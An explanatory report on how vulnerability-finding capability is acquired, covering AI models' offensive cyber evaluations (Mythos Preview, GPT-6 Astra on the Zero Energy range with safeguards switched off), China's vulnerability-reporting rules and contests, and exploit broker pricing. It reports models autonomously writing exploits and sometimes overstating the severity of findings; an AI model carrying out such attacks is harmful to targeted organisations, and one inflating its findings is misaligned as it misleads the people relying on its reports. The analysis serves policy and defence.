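# How attackers gain the ability to find software vulnerabilities, and how access controls on AI models can limit it

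## What it takes to find software flaws, and what AI has changed

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do things the software's owner did not permit, such as reading another customer's files or taking over the whole machine. Programs of any size contain vulnerabilities, nearly all introduced by mistake. Security people call a vulnerability a zero-day while the software's maker does not know about it or has not yet had time to fix it. The name refers to the number of days the maker has had to respond. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. A patch is the maker's fix, which customers receive as an update.

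People have searched for software vulnerabilities for decades, some to fix them and others to break into systems. For most of that time, the work depended on a small number of experts. In 2026, AI models began to do large parts of it for tens or hundreds of dollars a run, and who may use those models became a question of security policy.

### From a mistake in the code to a working exploit

Suppose a company sells a file-transfer program called Parcel, which several thousand businesses run on internet-facing servers. Its code has contained a mistake for nine years. Each incoming file has a label that gives the length of the file's name. Parcel reserves memory for a 256-character name but copies as many characters as the label specifies, without checking that they fit. A longer name overwrites whatever the program stores next to it in memory.

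Somebody first has to find the flaw. A researcher who has the source code can read it, looking for places where the program takes in data from untrusted sources. If the company ships only the finished program, the researcher must first reconstruct what the code does, a specialized skill called reverse engineering. A tool called a fuzzer can do some of the searching by feeding the program millions of randomly generated inputs and checking whether any of them crash it. Nobody can say in advance whether a search will take an afternoon or run for three months and find nothing. Even heavy searching misses flaws. FFmpeg, a video library that nearly every large video service relies on, is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes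 a vulnerability in FFmpeg that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed since 2010.

Confirming the flaw is quicker, and a competent programmer can do it in hours. The researcher runs Parcel with a memory-checking tool attached and sends it a file with a very long name. Parcel crashes, and the tool shows which write went out of bounds. The result is a proof of concept. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept establishes that someone can reach or reproduce the bug, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it.

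Crashing Parcel is only a nuisance. To break in, an attacker must run their own commands on the server, which means getting past the defences of a modern operating system. The system shuffles where things sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite something does not know what it is. It may also run the program in a sandbox, which gives it few rights over the rest of the machine. Getting past all this often takes a second or third vulnerability, used in sequence (a "chain"). This step requires the scarce expertise, and it can take an expert weeks. An exploit also has to be dependable, because an attacker may get only one attempt at a target. For this reason, as Cheng and colleagues note, stability matters a great deal in exploits that people buy and sell.

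An attacker stops at this point and keeps quiet. A defender reports the flaw to the maker in private and withholds the details for a fixed period while the maker prepares a patch. This is called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic, for example, allows 90 days plus 45. The fix to Parcel is a single check on the length of the name, which one engineer can write in a morning. Testing it, releasing it and getting several thousand businesses to install it take far longer. Until they install it, the flaw is an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known and its maker has fixed it, but it remains open on every machine that lacks the update. The patch points to the flaw, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues estimate that turning that comparison into an exploit has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks.

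Fixing software flaws has lately become the slow part of dealing with them. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight, according to its public disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

### Who wants the ability, and the four forms it comes in

Intelligence services want quiet access to particular people and institutions, and they can wait months for it. Many hand part of the work to contractors, private firms that find flaws and write attack software for governments. Criminal groups want money. Much of the time they get it with stolen passwords and old flaws that the victim never patched, so many of them don't need a zero-day. Defenders include security teams at software makers, volunteers who maintain open-source programs (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse), academics, and penetration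 testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems. Until someone reports the flaw in Parcel or attacks with it, a defender's work on it looks much the same as an attacker's, which causes much of the difficulty in controlling access to AI models.

Any of these groups can acquire the ability in four forms: a finished exploit, a tool, a skilled person, or an AI model.

A finished exploit requires the least knowledge from the person who gets it. The buyer of a Parcel exploit has to know how to operate it, but doesn't need to understand why it works. Once the company ships its patch, the exploit stops working on each server as customers install the update, and the customers most worth attacking tend to update first. The holder can't control when this happens. Another researcher may find the same flaw, or a victim may notice the intrusion and trace it back to the flaw, which becomes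 likelier with every use. The exploit keeps some value after the patch, since N-days account for a large share of real-world harm, but mostly against customers who are careless about updating.

The other forms outlast the patch because they can be used to produce the next exploit. A fuzzer can be run on another program, the person who found the flaw in Parcel has a fair idea where the same programmers repeated the mistake, and a model can be run again. Their limits differ. A fuzzer finds the kinds of flaw it can detect in a program, then reports nothing new until the code changes. A person takes years to train, works on one thing at a time and can resign. A user can run as many copies of a model as they can pay for, and whether anyone can take the model away from them depends on who holds its weights.

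Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users reach the model only through the developer's service or a cloud company's. The developer can therefore refuse a request, watch for misuse or close an account. An open-weight model's developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals, and no one can recall it. Access to the most capable models at the end of 2026 can be controlled because they are closed.

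### What models could do by the spring of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained for hacking, and declined to release it to the public. Anthropic first gave access to selected defenders through a scheme called Project Glasswing.

Carlini and colleagues tested it mostly on real open-source programs, because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody has found yet. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, gave the model a one-paragraph prompt essentially asking it to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to check it, and then either wrote a bug report or concluded that there was nothing to find. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely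 to contain a flaw. Another copy then weeded out trivial reports, and human experts checked the most serious ones before Anthropic sent them on. These are the same stages as in the Parcel story, but people took part only at the end.

The oldest flaw the model found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD. The thousand runs that led to this discovery cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed.

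The bigger change was in writing exploits. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old vulnerability in FreeBSD, a related system, and then, with no human help after the first request, wrote an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of a server. Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on exploiting known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Help Net Security reports in *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* that the test used 50 flaws, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 181 of those 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, so none of the 181 exploits would have taken over a real user's computer on its own.

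The model also exploited N-days, which are flaws that are already known. The researchers gave it a list of 100 in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the more complicated exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

The most telling evidence about who can attack may be an anecdote. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for a flaw that would give remote control of a machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. Carlini and colleagues do not say how often this worked. The model also failed at some tasks. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely but produced no remote exploit. It also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers'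 workloads apart, but could not turn it into anything usable.

All of this is Anthropic's account of its own model, and in April the company could give few details because software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws. Two academic benchmarks published by late May give a firmer comparison. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, automatically checks how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice on 21 of them. The only other model to get that far did so on two, and needed a proprietary set of supporting tools. On ExploitGym, which several universities built with help from AI developers, Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 solved 15, with a two-hour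 limit and some of the usual defences switched off.

### What the first outside users ran into

By mid-May several companies had used Mythos Preview, some alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and Axios collected their experiences in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had found 75 bugs with the new models, compared with its usual five to ten a month. About 30% of what the models flagged was false, though that share fell as the company gave them more information about the environment they were searching. XBOW, a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, had also tested Mythos Preview. In *Mythos for Offensive Security*, its head of AI, Ziegler (2026), called the model a major advance, especially when it had source code to read. XBOW was less impressed by the model's ability to confirm that an exploit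 worked, and found that it sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings.

The evidence conflicts on how accurately AI rates the severity of flaws. Anthropic's contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Help Net Security describes a set of 27 findings in which 14 ratings were wrong, 13 of them too high. Severity depends on how people install and use a program, which is hard to judge from the source code. With samples this small, the safest conclusion is that a team could not yet rely on the model to decide which reports to handle first.

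False positives depend at least partly on the kind of flaw. Anthropic's low error rates come from memory flaws like the one in Parcel, which a checking tool can confirm automatically. When the company sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real. No such tool exists for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, so somebody has to judge whether each one is real. A company scanning its whole product range will encounter many logic flaws.

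Mythos found only one real vulnerability in curl, a small program for transferring data that is built into an enormous number of devices. Curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the flaw was of low severity. The model's findings also included several false positives and another issue that the project decided did not matter. Sceptics could fairly take this as a sign that the April announcement had oversold the model. But a community effort that followed led to an update fixing 18 more flaws, four of medium severity and the rest low, as SecurityWeek reported in *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*. No single curl release had ever fixed more.

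Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' chief product officer, thought defenders should take little comfort from these findings. The models needed an experienced person to steer them, he told Axios, but the experience required is knowing how attacks work, which attackers already have. The findings also covered only models from the spring.

### An unaided break-in, December 2026

Finding a flaw in one program is only part of an attack on an organisation. The attacker must also move from machine to machine until they reach something valuable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well models can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model must work through by itself. In April the institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a weakly defended network whose designers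 had deliberately left a way in. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

The institute then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range that imitates the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The range has stronger controls and no deliberate route in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which the AI Security Institute published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke the range in every run they completed, with no human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

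| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The lucky OpenBSD run in April cost the same, but it was one of a thousand, so the real cost of the result was closer to $20,000. On Zero Energy, by contrast, neither Astra model failed in any run it completed, so each model's median cost is a fair estimate of the computing cost of a success. Both models also did original security research, forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen before on its ranges.

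*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) describes several ways in which the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the built-in refusals and separate filters that block risky security requests, so the result shows what the models can do but gives little indication of what an ordinary customer could get from them. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching, so the test cannot show whether a model would escape notice. The network was smaller than most real ones, with no cloud systems and no users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended, roughly that of an attacker who already has a foothold but no password. This error matters most for judging whether the models can get in from outside, and the institute plans to test the two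 starting points separately. It also regards the result as a minimum for what these models can do.

OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale. A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is relevant to the second criterion. The public evidence on zero-days in real systems is more mixed. SecurityWeek reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra made a perfect score on ExploitBench and came across two zero-days by itself during another evaluation. The testing company Irregular ran the same model against real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30%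 on medium and 39% on hard, each at least nearly double the rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved none of the challenges in the top class, "Elite".

Outside the laboratory, the effect showed first in repairs. Early in November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks to freely available hacking frameworks, cheap open models and illicitly resold access to paid models. But none of the weaknesses exploited was new (Martin,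 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*), so the attackers were exploiting known flaws faster, without needing zero-days.

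## How states train, recruit and oblige researchers to find flaws

An intelligence service can buy zero-days or build a supply at home. Outsiders know more about how China builds its supply than about any other country's efforts, because the Chinese government publishes its vulnerability rules, US prosecutors have indicted some of its hackers, and someone leaked internal files from one of its contractors in 2024.

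### From campus contests to security companies

In China, training starts at university, and by March 2023 more than 200 universities offered a degree in cybersecurity or information security (Benincasa 2024, *From Vegas to Chengdu*). Hacking contests are part of the teaching. In the most common kind, capture the flag, teams race to solve artificial puzzles, such as breaking into a program that the organisers wrote with a flaw in it. In a survey for a 2023 white paper prepared under the education ministry's guidance, 63% of institutions rated contests highly effective for training, and 75% paid students who did well in them. *Capture the (red) flag* (Cary and Benincasa 2024) analyses more than 120 contests held in China since 2004.

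In 2013 Blue Lotus, a team from Tsinghua University, reached the final of the best-known capture-the-flag contest, at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas. At least one Chinese team made the final every year from then until 2023. Baidu, Tencent and the security company Qihoo 360 began to sponsor teams, hire their members and sometimes buy whole teams. Other players founded start-ups that now sell automated flaw-finding systems to companies and government agencies. Members of an earlier generation of informal "red hacker" groups also went on to found security firms and build the security teams at Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, according to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank.

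The security services recruit on the same campuses. The security company Mandiant identified the computer science school at Zhejiang University, which has one of the strongest contest teams, as a source of recruits for Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese military. Intrusion Truth, an anonymous group that exposes Chinese state hackers, traced 13 front companies to a professor at Hainan University, including one that operated from the university library.

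A handful of people find a large share of the valuable flaws. Benincasa (2024), in *From World Champions to State Assets*, counted Chinese researchers' vulnerability reports to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android. One researcher, Yuki Chen, accounted for nearly 70% of his Qihoo 360 team's reports to Microsoft. He left in 2020 to help found Cyber Kunlun, after which Qihoo's reports to Microsoft collapsed and Cyber Kunlun's rose sharply. Between 2021 and 2023, Cyber Kunlun produced over 40% of all Chinese reports to Microsoft. Chen wrote over 60% of those, or about a quarter of the national total.

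### Keeping the flaws at home

In a second kind of contest, teams break into real, fully updated products, so each winning entry contains at least one zero-day. The leading event is Pwn2Own in Vancouver. Its organisers pass the flaws to the products' makers to fix. Chinese teams won 13% of the prize money there in 2014 and nearly 80% in 2017.

Chinese researchers then stopped competing abroad because China banned them from travelling to foreign contests. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) dates the ban to 2017 and attributes it to the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. The head of Qihoo 360 said that year that vulnerabilities were "important strategic resources" and should stay in China. Another company, Beijing Chaitin, told a newspaper that it would give priority to a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence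 agency.

A domestic replacement, the Tianfu Cup, opened in Chengdu in November 2018. In 2021 its contestants demonstrated 30 working exploits against major American products, 40% more than at Pwn2Own that year, and won $1.9 million. Only Chinese teams may enter, but capture-the-flag contests in China accept foreigners. Benincasa thinks this is because capture-the-flag contests don't oblige anyone to reveal a zero-day. Nobody at Pwn2Own tried to hack an iPhone or a Google Pixel in 2022 or 2023. Benincasa attributes this to the absence of the Chinese teams that had specialised in them, which is plausible, although phones also became harder to break into over those years.

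The 2023 Tianfu Cup shifted its focus towards Chinese products, in line with Beijing's wish to rely less on foreign technology. The contest returned on 29 and 30 January 2026 after a two-year gap, but the organisers published no results. The security firm Natto Thoughts, cited in Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy*, found that the Ministry of Public Security now organises it. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* lists the iPhone 17, Windows 11 and Chrome among the targets and puts the prize pool at one million yuan, about $140,000.

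### The 2021 reporting rule

Contests bring in only what researchers choose to enter. China's Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products reach much further. Three government bodies issued them in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September.

*Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), by two lawyers at the Beijing firm Han Kun, explains that the rule's reporting duty falls on companies that supply hardware or software products. A company must report any vulnerability it learns of in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Other organisations and individuals are only "encouraged" to report. People often describe the rule, not quite accurately, as an order to researchers to tell the government about any flaw within 48 hours, and Benincasa's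 article carries a correction on the point. Researchers may not, however, publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it, unless they first go through the maker and the government. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone overseas except the maker.

Suppose a researcher in Hangzhou finds the flaw in Parcel, the file-transfer program from the previous section. She may keep quiet, tell the Chinese government or tell Parcel's maker. If she tells the maker, and it does business in China, it has two days to tell the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso conclude that the result is "near total collection" of vulnerabilities discovered in China. That is probably an overstatement, because it assumes that foreign firms comply. Cary and Del Rosso confirmed from a membership list that some do, but could not say how many.

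The filing must include the product's name, model and version, along with the flaw's technical characteristics, its potential harm and how widely it applies, according to SESEC, a European standards office in China. According to an article reposted by Low (2023), the online form also includes a request for detailed proof of how the finder discovered the flaw and an optional field for uploading a proof of concept. Del Rosso argued in the article that even a bare description would give a state hacker a lead. She has a point, because most of the difficulty in finding a flaw is not knowing where to look.

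Under the 2021 text, a supplier that refused to correct a breach faced a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $70,000), and the person responsible faced one of up to 100,000 yuan. China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*), so the amounts may have changed, but the duty remains. According to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, the two-day deadline also applies to organisations that run networks. Duan and Xie listed only a duty for these organisations to check and repair vulnerabilities.

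The industry ministry first enforced the rule against Alibaba. In November 2021 an engineer at the company's cloud business found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component used in millions of programs. He reported it to the volunteers who maintain Log4j, as good practice required. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for failing to report the flaw to the state. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) concluded that the ministry appeared to have punished the company for doing more or less the right thing. Because Alibaba did not make Log4j, the suspension suggests that the ministry applies the duty to flaws in the products a company uses, as well as those it makes. Enforcement has been uneven. Pinduoduo, an online retailer, assembled a team of about 100 people to look for flaws in Android phones so that it could spy on customers and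 competitors, but Benincasa notes that it faced no penalty under the rule.

*Dragon Tails* also warned that the rule might discourage Chinese researchers from reporting to foreign companies at all. Benincasa's figures for the three big American programmes that pay for reports do not bear this out:

| Programme | Chinese reports per month, 2017–20 | From 2021 | Chinese share of reports, 2017–20 | From 2021 |
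|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 19 | 19 | over 50% | 35% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 | over 25% | 18% |
| Apple | 6 | 11 | about 15% | 28% |

The Apple figures stop in January 2022, and many reports to Apple and Microsoft were anonymous, so the shares are rough estimates. Makers of less prominent products may have fared worse. Cary and Del Rosso spoke to one foreign company that was reporting flaws in its own products to the Chinese ministry and getting nothing in return, while the number of reports it received from China fell sharply.

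### Two routes to the security ministry

The industry ministry is a regulator and does not run hacking operations, but Cary and Del Rosso traced where its reports go next. The rule obliges it to share them with the Ministry of Public Security and with CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs its own vulnerability database and gives partner organisations access so that they can protect their customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau; Beijing Topsec, a military contractor linked to the theft of data from the American health insurer Anthem; and a university centre that researches "attack and defense".

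The second route is older and more direct. The 13th Bureau runs a separate database, the CNNVD, and signs up private companies to supply it. Companies join voluntarily but must then meet quotas. A company in the top tier must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and hand over at least 35 vulnerabilities a year, five of them critical. The scheme had 15 member companies in 2016 and 151 in 2023. By adding up the minimum requirements, Cary and Del Rosso estimated that members employ 1,190 researchers and supply 1,955 vulnerabilities a year, 141 of them critical. The true totals could be much higher, or lower if the ministry does not enforce its quotas, and no public record would show which. Qihoo 360, Tencent and Cyber Kunlun, which employ the researchers who do most to secure Microsoft's products, are all in the top tier and have therefore promised vulnerabilities to Chinese intelligence.

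### The contractors in the i-Soon leak

Usually one group of people finds the flaws and another uses them to break into targets such as foreign ministries. China leaves much of the work of these break-ins to contractors. In February 2024, files from one contractor, Shanghai Anxun (known as i-Soon), appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, probably leaked by an unhappy employee. The company had worked for Chinese government clients for eight years, and its targets included at least 20 foreign governments and territories, among them India, Thailand, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

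The files describe i-Soon as often unsure what its customers wanted. Sometimes an agency asked it to break into a particular email server. At other times the company broke in on its own initiative and tried to sell what it had taken, using sample documents to show that the target was worth paying for. It trained staff on its own capture-the-flag platform, ran a contest called the Anxun Cup to attract recruits, and was the main sponsor of another contest that a leading DEF CON team had founded.

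i-Soon depended on the agencies for zero-days. In leaked chats, its chief executive, Wu Haibo, discussed whether the company could get hold of flaws from the Tianfu Cup. As Benincasa reconstructs the process from the leak, security agencies collect what contestants submit and pass it to their provincial branches, which forward it to contractors. Benincasa therefore divides Chinese hackers into two groups: well-known researchers who find flaws and may not know what becomes of them, and obscure contractors who use them. The contractors rarely appear in contests or in the American reward programmes. This could mean that they are less skilled at attacking phones and browsers, but Benincasa calls the evidence thin.

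### Did the reported flaws end up in attacks?

The reporting duty, the sharing with CNCERT/CC and the partner list are in Chinese government documents. No published document shows that a state hacker learned of a particular flaw from a company's mandatory report. Cary and Del Rosso infer that this happens with some flaws, largely because organisations with offensive missions have access to the reports and would be foolish to ignore them.

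The best evidence that the ministry would behave this way predates the rule. In 2017 the threat intelligence company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that the CNNVD, the security ministry's own database, was slow to publish severe vulnerabilities, some of which Chinese hackers were using in the meantime. The database's operators then removed historical data from its website.

The evidence is more direct for contests, though it falls short of a traced case. An iPhone exploit shown at the first Tianfu Cup resembled one that attackers used against Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim minority that China keeps under heavy surveillance (Insurance Journal, 2025). Together with Wu's chats, this resemblance makes it hard to dismiss the idea that exploits pass from contests to attackers.

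The evidence about the 2021 rule is statistical and weaker. A CNCERT/CC database for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but ten in 2022. Since the database publishes flaws once a patch exists, Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the industry ministry was receiving reports and not telling the systems' makers. Researchers may also have found or filed fewer flaws. Microsoft saw Chinese groups use more zero-days in the rule's first year and called the rule a likely cause, but it had less than twelve months of data.

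Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* reports that observed Chinese use of zero-days has fallen since 2023, and interprets this as a sign of stockpiling. But if a rise in attacks is evidence that the rule supplies flaws for them, a fall can't easily be evidence of the same thing. China might be stockpiling flaws, but its hackers might also have become better at hiding, or have found that old flaws work well enough.

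Benincasa points out that Chinese researchers still report hundreds of flaws a year to American companies, which fix them, so it is unclear why the same flaws would be of much use to a spy. Part of the answer must be that a spy can use a flaw before it is patched. Mandiant put the average time from report to patch at nine days in 2018 and 2019, which would give anyone who learned of a flaw on day two a week to use it. If the maker took the full 90 days that disclosure deadlines typically allow, they would have almost three months. It seems very likely that the security ministry examines the flaws it receives for use in attacks, and likely that the 2021 rule has increased the number it receives, though by how much is unknown.

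### North Korea, Russia and the United States

North Korea has no commercial security industry to draw on, so the state trains its own hackers. Defectors say teachers pick out children gifted at mathematics and send them to special schools in Pyongyang. The best go on to institutions such as Kim Chaek University of Technology and then to military and intelligence units. South Korea's defence ministry, in its 2022 white paper, estimated the force at about 6,800 people. The training system is smaller and more expensive than China's, but its graduates can't leave for a better-paid job. The hackers also take shortcuts, such as approaching foreign security researchers under false identities.

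Russia's intelligence services have their own hacking units but also recruit outsiders, including criminals. When the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Russian security company Positive Technologies in April 2021, it accused the firm of hosting conventions at which the services recruited. The company denied wrongdoing. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, with directing and paying two criminal hackers to break into Yahoo, in a theft that affected at least 500 million accounts. An arrangement like this requires almost no training by the state, but limits it to the skills the criminals already have.

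In the United States, no law obliges researchers or companies to give the government every flaw they find. Agencies employ their own researchers and buy much of what they don't find themselves from specialist contractors such as Trenchant, part of the American defence company L3Harris. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) argues that this supply is too small and too slow to match China's. American agencies favour large defence companies as suppliers and insist on exploits that are very reliable and hard to detect, which raises the price. Domestic training concentrates on defending systems, so the agencies rely on foreign talent. In a conference talk on the same research, DeSombre Bernsen adds that agencies sometimes stop answering suppliers in the middle of a contract. China spreads its contracts among many smaller buyers and pays researchers less.

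The research included more than 30 interviews, but Uren (2025) points out in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* that the interviewees came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The account of American buying is therefore first-hand, while the Chinese half relies more on contest records and the i-Soon files. Insiders complain about waste and delay in Washington, but an outsider reading those sources would not see any similar problems in China.

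Copying China's rule would have its own drawbacks. When the European Union proposed that software publishers report unresolved vulnerabilities to an EU agency within 24 hours, senior figures from over 50 organisations objected that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a live database of unpatched flaws. Cary and Del Rosso also advise the US government against a reporting duty, because it does not defend private networks and could use the reports for little except attacks.

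### AI in the Chinese system

China was trying to automate this work long before Mythos Preview. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for programs that could find, exploit and patch flaws without human help. CSET's *Robot Hacking Games* (2021) describes how China responded with a series of similar government-backed contests. DeSombre Bernsen found that by 2025 China's offensive hacking industry had close ties to its AI institutions.

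In June 2026 Qihoo 360 presented a model that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the Chinese Mythos. According to *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* (2026), Zhou said that it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105. The total exceeds the minimum that all 151 CNNVD companies together must submit to the security ministry in a year, and the confirmed flaws alone are three times a top-tier company's annual quota. Zhou also said the model was 20 to 30% behind its American rivals. No published test supports either claim.

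State-owned companies are also building such systems. *How Did China Mobile's AI Agent Score on a Brutal Global Cybersecurity Benchmark?* (2026), citing state media, reports that the company's agent, TieYing, reproduced 96.35% of the flaws in CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. CyberGym uses old flaws in open-source programs, so the score is weak evidence that TieYing can find new ones. In August 2026 the Hong Kong government and a mainland state research institute were among the hosts of a contest in which teams built AI agents to find vulnerabilities in a simulated network. It drew 290 teams, according to Qianlong's report on the first AI cybersecurity challenge (2026), and the organisers presented it as an exercise in defence.

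This evidence shows a top-tier supplier to the Ministry of State Security using AI to find flaws, but it doesn't show the ministry itself using AI to find flaws or to exploit them in attacks. Flaws found by the supplier's model count toward its quota just as those found by its researchers do. Unlike Yuki Chen, a model can't leave for another employer. Because these models run in China, American rules on who may use Claude or GPT don't apply to them.

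## Buying flaws from brokers and insiders

A government or gang that can't find software flaws itself can buy them from someone who has. The sellers are mostly independent researchers and small companies, plus a few people who steal from their employers. Many of them deal with exploit brokers, firms that buy exploits and resell them, often to governments. A researcher who doesn't know a government customer will probably need a broker, DeSombre Bernsen told Lawfare, and then may not know who ends up using the flaw, because brokers also sell to other brokers. According to the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026), which draws on roundtable interviews with experts, researchers and policymakers still struggle to understand the brokers' role. Most of what outsiders know comes from one hacked company, one criminal case and the brokers' own advertising.

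### Deals between people who don't trust each other

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in Parcel decides to sell it. If she shows a broker how her exploit works before being paid, the broker no longer needs to pay her, but a broker who pays first may get an exploit that doesn't work.

Brokers deal with this by buying in stages. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, set up a website for this in 2018. A researcher submits an exploit and reviews it with the company. The two sides then agree a contract for the finished product and test the code before Crowdfense pays, according to Help Net Security's *Crowdfense launches Vulnerability Research Hub for top security researchers*. Another buyer, Netragard (2010), published rules under which the researcher owned the exploit until a late step in the process. Netragard promised to destroy everything it had received if the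 researcher pulled out before then, but the researcher had no obvious way to check that it had done so.

The hacked company is Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker whose emails leaked in 2015. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the emails to reconstruct how the company bought zero-days. Many suppliers would sell only to governments, so the company bought from small, little-known ones instead. One of them, Vitaliy Toropov, sold it exploits for Flash, then a very common browser plug-in. According to the copy of the study that Misovic (2015) posted to a mailing list, Hacking Team had three days to test the first exploit and offered to fly Toropov to Milan for the test. He trusted the company to test the code without him.

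Buyers can test whether an exploit works today but not how long it will last, so they pay in instalments. Brokers typically pay half up front, a quarter after 30 days if nobody has discovered the flaw, and the last quarter 30 days later, according to The Register's *So you've got a zero-day* (2018). Toropov's terms were about the same. On a $100,000 sale, the Parcel researcher would get $75,000 if the company patched the flaw on day 40. Instalments shift some of the risk to her and give her a reason not to tip off Parcel or sell the flaw again, at least for two months.

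An exclusivity clause forbids a researcher from selling the same flaw again. Each extra user makes the flaw more likely to be discovered, so a buyer who wants quiet access for a long time will pay more to be the only one. Netragard required exclusivity on everything it bought. The clause binds the researcher, but the broker may still sell the flaw to several customers. Hacking Team charged its government clients for access to its collection of flaws, and the Czech Republic paid more than €80,000 a year.

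### What brokers offer, and for what

Some brokers publish price lists. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* compiled several of them in early 2026, alongside the prizes at the Pwn2Own contests, which TrendAI runs. The first two columns show advertised maximums or ranges, and nobody outside the firms knows how often they pay those amounts.

| Target | Crowdfense offer (2024) | Zerodium offer (last public list) | Pwn2Own prize (2023–24) |
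|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone, no action by the user | $5m–7m | $2m | $250,000 |
| Android phone, no action by the user | $5m | $2.5m | $250,000 |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5m | $500,000 | $85,000–200,000 |
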